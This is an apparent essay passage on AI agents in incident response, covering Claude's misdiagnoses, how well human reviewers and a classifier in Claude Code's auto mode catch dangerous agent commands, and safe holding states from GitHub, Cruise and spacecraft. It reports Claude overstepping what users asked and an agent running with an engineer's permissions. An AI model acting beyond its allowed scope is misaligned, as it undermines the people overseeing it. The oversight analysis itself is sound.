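Palcuie has a more specific doubt, based on a failure that recurs at Anthropic. A language model keeps a cache of intermediate results from the text it has already processed, to avoid reprocessing that text for each new word. When servers lose this cache, they have to redo much of that work. On a graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear. Each time Palcuie asked Claude about such a graph, it concluded that demand had risen and recommended adding servers, when the remedy was to repair the cache.

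Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. Adding the lesson to its written instructions helped with this failure, but Claude kept confusing correlation with causation in other failures. An inexperienced engineer who read its answer would probably believe it. A more useful instruction might be to check something that differs between the two explanations, such as whether customers had sent more new requests or the servers were repeating old work. The Kiro agent did this kind of check when it traced errors to two groups of servers instead of accepting that the whole model was short of capacity.

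Palcuie gave the talk in March 2026, and newer models may make this mistake less often. Even in the talk, Palcuie didn't want to keep Claude away from incidents. On New Year's Eve, Claude traced a burst of errors to about 200 accounts, each sending exactly 22 images, and then to about 4,000 accounts created in bulk. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and missed the fraud. Where a rollback is easy, Palcuie would try it and see whether the errors fall, which is also the right choice under the threshold formula when the diagnosis is uncertain and a mistake would do little harm.

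Anthropic has since made Claude the first responder for failures in the systems that build and test Anthropic's code. These failures mainly delay the company's own engineers, so mistakes do less harm than on a service that customers use. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag that someone had turned on that morning and judged the flag safe to turn off. A human turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the tests' settings were back to normal.

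Most of Claude's fixes there are code changes that the on-call engineer reviews and releases. A separate agent can turn feature flags up or down by itself during a release, and these changes are among the easiest to reverse. The agent uses the permissions of the engineer who built it, which Google's rules prohibit.

Palcuie also worries that engineers will lose their skills. Junior engineers learn on the easier incidents, but companies give those to agents first, so the engineers may be unprepared for a major outage that the agent can't fix. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, however, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growth in software, and want engineers to design the agents' limits instead. But AI Operator escalates the incidents it can't diagnose, so the engineers who receive them still need to know how to work without it.

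## Approval requests that people grant without checking

Google's L2 agents, AWS's DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Review mode all rely on a person to stop a bad fix. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has long relied on its users too, asking for their approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. Those who tire of answering can skip every request by turning on a setting Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

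Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second language model handles most approvals for the user. It blocks commands that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, and Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a human has to step in. In early tests, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases of Claude overstepping. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August 2026. By then users were approving 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

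### What a high approval rate shows

If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer and someone who rejects three at random would both approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This suggests that they read plans more closely than command requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

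Hospitals have the same difficulty with software that warns doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs. At the hospital studied in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. That rate alone doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes, because many of the warnings may not have mattered. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often. They judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 put patients at greater risk of harm, such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

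### How often reviewers miss a bad request

A better test is to give reviewers requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the request changed, so the command could not run. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode, an automatic check, blocked 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding human approval would have helped little.

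The testers weren't working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer repairing a live service. Anthropic also had an interest in the result. But independent researchers have found high error rates too. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one unsafe request, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file that actually contained the raw invoices. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request accepted 55% of the unsafe actions.

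People can also be confident when they are wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers received code from an agent, some of which had defects that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

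AI training doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course could consult ChatGPT on six cases. The half who got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases had the right first-choice diagnosis 76% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole gap came from those three cases, accuracy on them was about 29 points lower.

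None of these experiments tested on-call engineers during an outage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so engineers who answer for a live service may be more careful. Senja and colleagues report that engineers at the company where they tested ARGUS verify each command before running it. However, ARGUS is read-only, so those engineers have to run the commands themselves, which takes more thought than pressing a button to approve them. The study also covered only one team.

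### When approval is worth the wait

Suppose the online shop's agent is right 90% of the time, and waiting for approval delays each fix by 10 minutes during an outage that costs $1,000 a minute. The delay prolongs the outage only when the fix is right, so it costs $9,000 on average. In return, the reviewer may stop the 10% of fixes that are wrong. A reviewer who catches every wrong fix is worth the delay only if a wrong fix costs more than $90,000. If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, that threshold rises to $300,000.

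Reviewers also reject some good fixes. At the shop, each of these rejections costs another $10,000, because the engineer needs 10 more minutes to end the outage by hand. Approval also has to be better than leaving the whole outage to the engineer, who takes 25 minutes and, in this example, makes no mistakes when working alone. For illustration, the table uses error rates from the experiments, including those for a fuller approval screen that Hossain and colleagues designed. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe requests its testers rejected, so the table assumes none.

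| Reviewer | Wrong fixes caught | Right fixes rejected | Beats the agent acting alone if a wrong fix costs | Beats leaving it to the engineer if a wrong fix costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | over $90,000 | any amount |
| Hossain and colleagues, fuller screen | 76% | 14% | over $135,000 | under $320,000 |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 45% | 8% | over $217,000 | under $150,000 |
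| Catches 30% | 30% | 0% | over $300,000 | under $129,000 |
| Anthropic's testers | 14% | 0% (assumed) | over $663,000 | under $104,000 |

For the last three reviewers, approval is never the best choice. The shop should let the agent act alone if a wrong fix costs less than $180,000, and have the engineer diagnose the outage independently if it costs more. Approval is useful at this shop only if the reviewer catches more than about half of the wrong fixes.

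The result depends on how long approval takes. If the engineer is already at a desk and can answer in two minutes, the delay costs $1,800 on average, and even the reviewer who catches 30% is better than no reviewer once a wrong fix costs more than $60,000. At night, the engineer spends most of a 10-minute delay waking up and logging in, so hurrying the decision saves little. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds with the fuller screen and 16 with the ordinary request. The extra 17 seconds would cost the shop about $280.

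### Too many requests

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. But working programmers describe a similar decline. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

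Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

Doctors' experience suggests that unimportant requests can also make people less attentive to important ones. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that fatigue from one type of alert may make doctors less responsive to other types. Suppose the shop's agent makes 20 requests a week, and a mistake would cost $200,000 on each of two requests and $2,000 on each of the other 18. If reviewing all 20 lowers the engineer's catch rate on the two serious ones from 75% to 30%, the extra missed mistakes cost $18,000 a week on average. Reviewing the other 18 saves at most $3,600 a week, before counting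 the delays.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. The simulation assumes that people tire rather than testing whether they do, but it shows how asking less often could be safer. For a similar reason, Google's *On-Call* sets a target of no more than two incidents per shift for human responders.

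### Too little practice

An engineer can also see too few incidents. The shop has two serious outages a month, so four engineers sharing the work would each handle about six a year. If an agent took over 80% of the outages, each engineer would handle about one a year. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose their skills, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in factories in 1983.

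Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, predicts that AI will shorten most incidents but that complex ones will take much longer. Kalache works for Rootly, which has helped build incident simulations for engineers, and offers no data for the prediction. Elizabeth (2026), in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, cites some evidence from medicine, a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After a period of using AI, their detection rate without it was 22%, down from 28%. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and missing a growth in an image is a different mistake from misjudging a rollback.

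Skill seems to matter when people review an agent's work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the radiologists showed the same pattern. Programmers who used AI agents more often did not do measurably better or worse. If engineers lose skill through lack of practice, they will probably catch fewer of an agent's mistakes, and their team may not notice because the approval rate will look the same as before.

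Long before Google had AI agents, its *Being On-Call* recommended limiting the number of engineers who share on-call duty, so that each handles enough incidents to stay familiar with the system. Kalache recommends simulators, which airlines use to rehearse rare failures, but rehearsal doesn't guarantee a correct response. Kalache's example is TransAsia Airways Flight 235, which lost power from one engine shortly after take-off. The crew misidentified the problem, and the aircraft crashed 117 seconds after the first warning.

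### Attention that agents free up

However, an agent that handles routine cases leaves people more time for difficult ones. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this for Microsoft with 167 security analysts, who sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on each malicious email than those working without it, while their total time was about the same. They also didn't simply trust the agent when it flagged an email as malicious. When the flag was wrong, they agreed with it 54% of the time, while analysts without the agent made the same mistake 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

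The analysts became less careful when the agent reported no problem. When it wrongly called a malicious email harmless, they missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Bono concludes that people shouldn't review the agent's "harmless" verdicts, since they mostly agree with those verdicts. This makes sense if the agent rarely misses a threat. People would similarly overlook problems in alerts that an operations agent wrongly closed, so a company that follows Bono's advice needs another way to find those mistakes, such as diagnosing a small sample of closed alerts from scratch.

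Saving people time also doesn't by itself restore the practice they lose. The analysts still handled malicious emails every day, but on-call engineers at the shop would go months without practicing on a serious outage unless the company used some of the time saved for drills.

### Getting a more careful review

Sending fewer approval requests should help, but it matters which ones remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Some were asked to approve or reject each of its 18 actions. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which cut the requests to about 11. The people with rules let more unwanted actions through. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions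 they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action.

A company should therefore settle as many decisions as it can in advance. It can let the agent make easily reversed fixes by itself, forbid the most destructive actions, and have people review the rest, much as Google sends only critical or unusually risky actions for approval. Microsoft's advice to automate whatever people consistently approve is less safe because repeated approval may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn. For the remaining requests, human review may still justify the delay. Even Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves.

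Requests should also show what an action will do. The fuller screen that Hossain and colleagues designed repeats the user's original instruction, shows the exact action and states its combined effect with earlier steps. It reduced approvals of unsafe actions from 55% to 24%. Most of the gain came from the added information, since a plain list of the same facts in time order reduced approvals to 32.5%. The difference between the two formats could be chance. At Knight Capital, a request to remove the new code from seven servers would have looked reasonable, but someone might have refused it if it had also stated that flagged orders would keep arriving and that the old code would handle them.

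The agent could also show the strongest alternative to its diagnosis. No experiment seems to have tested this for outages, and related results are mixed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that listed an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error. Earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. The agent should therefore include a quick way to test the alternative. For the shop's rollback, it could write that an expired certificate would cause the same errors, and link to the certificate's expiry date.

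Another remedy is to have reviewers commit to their own view first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. An engineer could look at the graphs and write down a likely cause before opening the agent's diagnosis. Asking the engineer to predict what the fix will change, and by when, might also help, because that is hard to do without understanding the fix. If this took an extra minute, it would cost the shop $900 on average. If it also raised the share of wrong fixes caught from 30% to 60%, it would pay for itself whenever a wrong fix costs more than $30,000.

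Finally, a company can measure its reviewers' attention by planting bad proposals, as Anthropic did. It should plant them in drills or among routine requests, because a fake proposal during an outage would waste time, and it must ensure that approving one can't carry it out. It also needs many tests, because a team that catches six of 20 planted proposals could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%. That range includes both a reviewer who is nearly useless to the shop and one who is just good enough.

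Planted proposals might also make reviewers more alert, though perhaps not for long. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a team's catch rate stays low, the company should stop counting approval as a safeguard and instead restrict what the agent can do.

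## GitHub and Cruise: holding a system in a safe state while the cause is unknown

A holding state stops harm from growing while nobody knows the cause, which can give a reviewer more time to examine a proposed fix. Spacecraft engineers have relied on holding states for decades, because a spacecraft can run into trouble when nobody on Earth is able to respond.

### Safe mode in spacecraft

On 23 February 2009, NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter unexpectedly rebooted its computer while it was behind Mars, then entered safe mode. NASA JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes safe mode as a precaution the spacecraft is programmed to take when it has no more specific response to a condition. The orbiter's solar panels kept generating power and it stayed in contact with Earth, at first sending 40 bits a second. Engineers could look for the cause without rushing, and expected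 to need at least a few days to restore normal operations.

In safe mode, a spacecraft turns off non-essential equipment but keeps itself powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands. Engineers can check all three conditions without knowing what went wrong. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) gives this as the usual definition and draws on 240 safe-mode events from 21 spacecraft. It counts the time lost from each event until normal operations resume, including any delay before someone notices.

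A system can lose useful work while it waits in a safe state. NASA's Juno spacecraft entered safe mode about an hour before its closest approach to Jupiter on 4 April 2025, and again 45 minutes after. NASA JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025) reports that its scientific instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. The Mars orbiter may have lost days of observations to a false alarm, because one possible trigger was a wrong voltage reading that lasted nine millionths of a second.

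### Holding states in computing

Computer services have several equivalents of safe mode. Each one stops some activity that might be adding to the harm, and each can go wrong:

| Holding state | What stops | What continues | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only service | Changes to data | Viewing existing data | Other software keeps retrying the changes |
| Paused jobs | Background work, such as sending notifications | Most of the service | One of the paused jobs was freeing disk space |
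| Frozen releases | New code and settings | The versions already running | A half-finished release leaves servers on different versions |
| Shed load | Some incoming requests | Service for everyone else | Rejected customers retry and add to the load |
| Last known good configuration | New settings | The service, on settings that used to work | The old settings don't suit the current data |

Some of these are also ordinary mitigations, such as Cloudflare's return to an old bot file. A holding state differs in that responders choose it because they expect it to limit the harm whatever the cause turns out to be, even if it leaves the fault in place.

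Spacecraft designers also use a last known good configuration against cyberattacks. The Aerospace Corporation's *Not being able to recover from cyberattack* describes a "cyber-safe mode" that runs only validated software and settings. It warns that a safe mode must not make the spacecraft more vulnerable, so authentication and encryption should stay on. An online service needs the same care if its emergency mode bypasses a failing login system.

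### GitHub's day of reduced service

At 22:52 UTC on 21 October 2018, maintenance work at GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut a network connection for 43 seconds. GitHub's database management software responded by moving the live databases from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that the West Coast databases never received. The West Coast then began accepting new changes, so neither side had a complete record.

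According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), alerts began at 22:54, and by 23:02 engineers could see that many databases were in an unexpected arrangement. At 23:07 they locked the tools for releasing software so that nobody could introduce another change. At 23:19 they paused two services whose background jobs were writing more data: webhooks, which automatically notify other companies' software of events such as new code, and GitHub Pages, which builds websites for users.

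GitHub kept the West Coast databases live and rebuilt the East Coast ones from backups, because the West Coast had by then accepted nearly 40 minutes of users' changes and switching straight back would have put those at risk. GitHub's applications were still on the East Coast and couldn't work properly with the delay of sending each change across the country, so many people couldn't use the site.

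The live databases were back on the East Coast at 11:12 the next morning, but many of the copies that users read from were hours out of date. These copies caught up by 16:24. GitHub finished the paused work at 23:03, after 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service.

In return, GitHub lost no user data, although its staff were still reconciling the few seconds of stranded East Coast changes by hand when it published its analysis. One of its busiest groups of databases had 954 such changes, made within the 43 seconds of the disconnection at most. At that rate, the group would have taken in more than 50,000 changes over 40 minutes. GitHub believes the long disruption was worth it. Outsiders can't check that judgement because GitHub doesn't estimate how much the disruption harmed its customers, but users could catch up on delayed work more easily than they could recreate lost changes.

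When GitHub ended the hold, more than five million webhook messages and 80,000 website builds were waiting. As it began sending the messages, it dropped about 200,000 because they had passed an expiry limit. Engineers paused the work again and released a change to raise the limit, so even a release freeze needs a way to make exceptions. The hold also delayed GitHub's explanation to customers, because GitHub published its own announcements through GitHub Pages.

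If GitHub had held the databases in a read-only state from 23:02, when engineers discovered the problem, the West Coast databases would have had about 10 minutes of new changes instead of 40. That might have made it practical to save those changes separately and return to the East Coast sooner. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a read-only site would have stopped everyone from saving work. But an operations agent could check where the live databases are within seconds of an alert, when a hold would keep the most recovery options open.

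### How holding changes the threshold

The online shop can hold its failing checkout in a safe state by switching off payment and letting customers keep their baskets. Suppose this cuts the loss from $1,000 to $400 a minute because many customers return to pay later. Leaving the outage to the engineer for 25 minutes then costs $10,000 instead of $25,000. A correct rollback still takes 5 minutes but now costs $2,000, so its benefit falls from $20,000 to $8,000. A wrong rollback still does $60,000 of harm, so the threshold for rolling back rises from 75% to 60,000 / 68,000, or 88%.

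For the agent's 70% diagnosis, the average costs are:

| Choice | Checkout left failing | Payment switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back at once | $29,000 | $22,400 |
| Escalate | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Two-minute check that is right 90% of the time, then decide | $15,460 | $7,264 |

The best plan is still to run the check, and each extra minute of checking now costs $252 on average instead of $630. The agent can still make some fixes while holding the system in a safe state. The threshold for the rollback, which is easy to reverse and does only $2,000 of harm when it is wrong, rises from 9% to 20%. The agent should switch off payment and roll back immediately.

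Holding also lowers the cost of waiting for approval. When the agent was right 90% of the time, a perfect reviewer who took 10 minutes was worth the delay only if a wrong fix cost more than $90,000. With payment switched off, that threshold falls to $36,000. The reviewer who catches 30% of wrong fixes is still never the best choice, because holding reduces the cost of the engineer's time by the same proportion.

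Switching off payment saves $600 a minute if the checkout has failed, but loses $400 a minute if the checkout is healthy and a faulty monitor raised the alert. The agent should therefore hold only if the probability that the checkout has failed, for whatever reason, is above 400 / (400 + 600), or 40%. A single test payment can usually show whether it has failed.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

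The shop's calculation assumes that switching off payment does no harm beyond lost sales. But moving to a supposedly safe state can do serious harm if the diagnosis is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

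The second movement was a safety routine. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either kept the car still or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on whom or what the car had hit, which part of the car was involved and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash or block an ambulance.

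Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate why the software chose wrongly, and published Exponent's findings with some parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it. It recorded a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, and chose to pull over.

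The car was already in the outermost lane, so it would not have needed to move even after a real side impact. But its map mislabelled that lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a valid place to stop. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

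The industry calls the stopped position at the end of such a routine a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be. Pulling over lowers the risk if the pedestrian is clear of the car, but greatly increases it if she is underneath. The manoeuvre was therefore closer to acting on one diagnosis than to holding the car in a safe state.

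Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, despite public pressure not to block roads. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later interview, one of them had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could hear the bumps. The risk of another vehicle hitting a stationary car is small over ten or twenty seconds, and that wait would probably have been long enough for someone to tell the car not to move. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have investigated before driving on.

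Cruise later changed the software so that the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the old version could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles before the crash, so they could easily have had no such collision even though the safety routine was defective.

NASA found a comparable weakness after it lost the Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) describes simulations of a propellant leak, which was only a possible cause of the loss. The simulated leak sent the spacecraft into an uncontrolled spin, and the software meant to protect the spacecraft would have prevented it from steadying itself.

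### What a holding state needs

A holding state has to be safe under every explanation that responders haven't ruled out. Disconnecting from the market would have met this condition at Knight Capital, but switching off payment at the shop may not. If the database is damaging whatever customers save, keeping more baskets could make the damage worse. Suppose that would cost another $100,000. Switching off payment saves $15,000 compared with waiting for the engineer, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of such a fault reaches 15%. The agent should then make the whole shop read-only.

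The agent also needs to know how much harm each minute of holding does and roughly how long the hold will last. GitHub repeatedly underestimated the time. At 6:51 it expected to recover in two hours. It estimated another hour and a half at 9:47 and another hour at 11:56, but the databases weren't in sync until 16:24 (GitHub, 2018). Engineers had assumed that the copies would catch up at a steady rate, but progress slowed, and more changes arrived as people in Europe and America started work.

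A longer wait can reverse the decision. If the shop's engineer needs two hours instead of 25 minutes, holding costs $48,000, and a correct rollback saves $46,000. The threshold for the $60,000 rollback falls to 57%, so the agent should act on its 70% diagnosis. The $400 a minute may also be too low for a two-hour hold, because customers will eventually buy elsewhere.

For this reason, a hold needs a time limit from the start. The limit should be shorter than the life of anything that can expire, such as a customer's basket or GitHub's webhook messages. The agent should also have a planned next step for when the limit is reached, such as paging a second engineer or recalculating its threshold with the new waiting time.

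Finally, someone must have tested how to leave the safe state. GitHub tested restoring its backups every day, but it had never had to rebuild an entire group of databases from them, and it hadn't planned for 17 hours of waiting messages. Clearing the backlog took a little over six hours, at an average of more than 13,000 messages a minute, and GitHub had to avoid overwhelming the companies that received them. The shop would face a smaller surge when it switched payment back on and every waiting customer tried to pay. It could rehearse on a quiet night by holding payment for five minutes and letting customers back in gradually.

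### Holding the agent and holding the service

Several recent designs restrict what the agent itself can do. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) limits an agent that behaves abnormally to read-only or search-only work and quarantines any tool or data source connected with the problem. For example, if a hospital's assistant tries to open the records of patients its doctor isn't treating, it can still summarise authorised charts but can't make new queries or change anything. *AOI* (2026) assigns investigation and changes to separate agents from the start. The first has read-only access, the second works through a controlled gate, and a coordinating agent decides which to use.

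The software in *AIR* that responds to agents' own mistakes also has a containment stage, but it relies on the agent to recognise the problem and carry out the remedy. The paper suggests that the agent report its confidence and pass doubtful cases to a human or a separate check, though that confidence would need calibrating. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping the traditional controls available so that people can always take over, and says agents still need better ways to recover from their own failures.

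These measures limit the harm an agent can do, but they don't reduce the harm from the outage. If the shop's agent switches to read-only work because its diagnosis is uncertain, the checkout still loses $1,000 a minute. Similarly, when STRATUS undoes a failed repair, it returns the service to a state in which it was already failing.

Bindschaedler's restricted agent comes closer to holding a system in a safe state, because limiting incoming requests is one of its seven permitted actions. A company could add other holding states to such a list, such as pausing a named group of jobs or switching off payments. Engineers can usually reverse these in minutes, so the agent could start one without approval and page the engineer at the same time. The company would still have to check each holding state against the faults that might occur, as Cruise's routine shows.

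### Systems that can't wait

Some systems have no safe state at certain moments. NASA JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) makes a safe, commandable state the main goal of a spacecraft's automatic protection, except during critical events. A spacecraft that interrupts the engine burn meant to put it into orbit may never get there. An aircraft in flight can't stop either, though the Kegworth pilots could have left the suspect engine idling.

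The New Horizons team had only one chance to observe Pluto up close, during the spacecraft's 2015 flyby, so it planned an "encounter mode" that ruled out the usual safe mode. If the computer reset, it would restart and rejoin the schedule in about seven minutes, according to The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*. The team planned each of the most important observations more than once, at least seven minutes apart, so that a single reset couldn't ruin every attempt.

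A service that routes emergency calls always has the same problem, since someone could die during any minute of holding. Its operators can't wait for a diagnosis, so they need a second system that is already running and doesn't share the first one's software or settings. An agent could then send calls to the second system at the first sign of trouble and look for the cause later.
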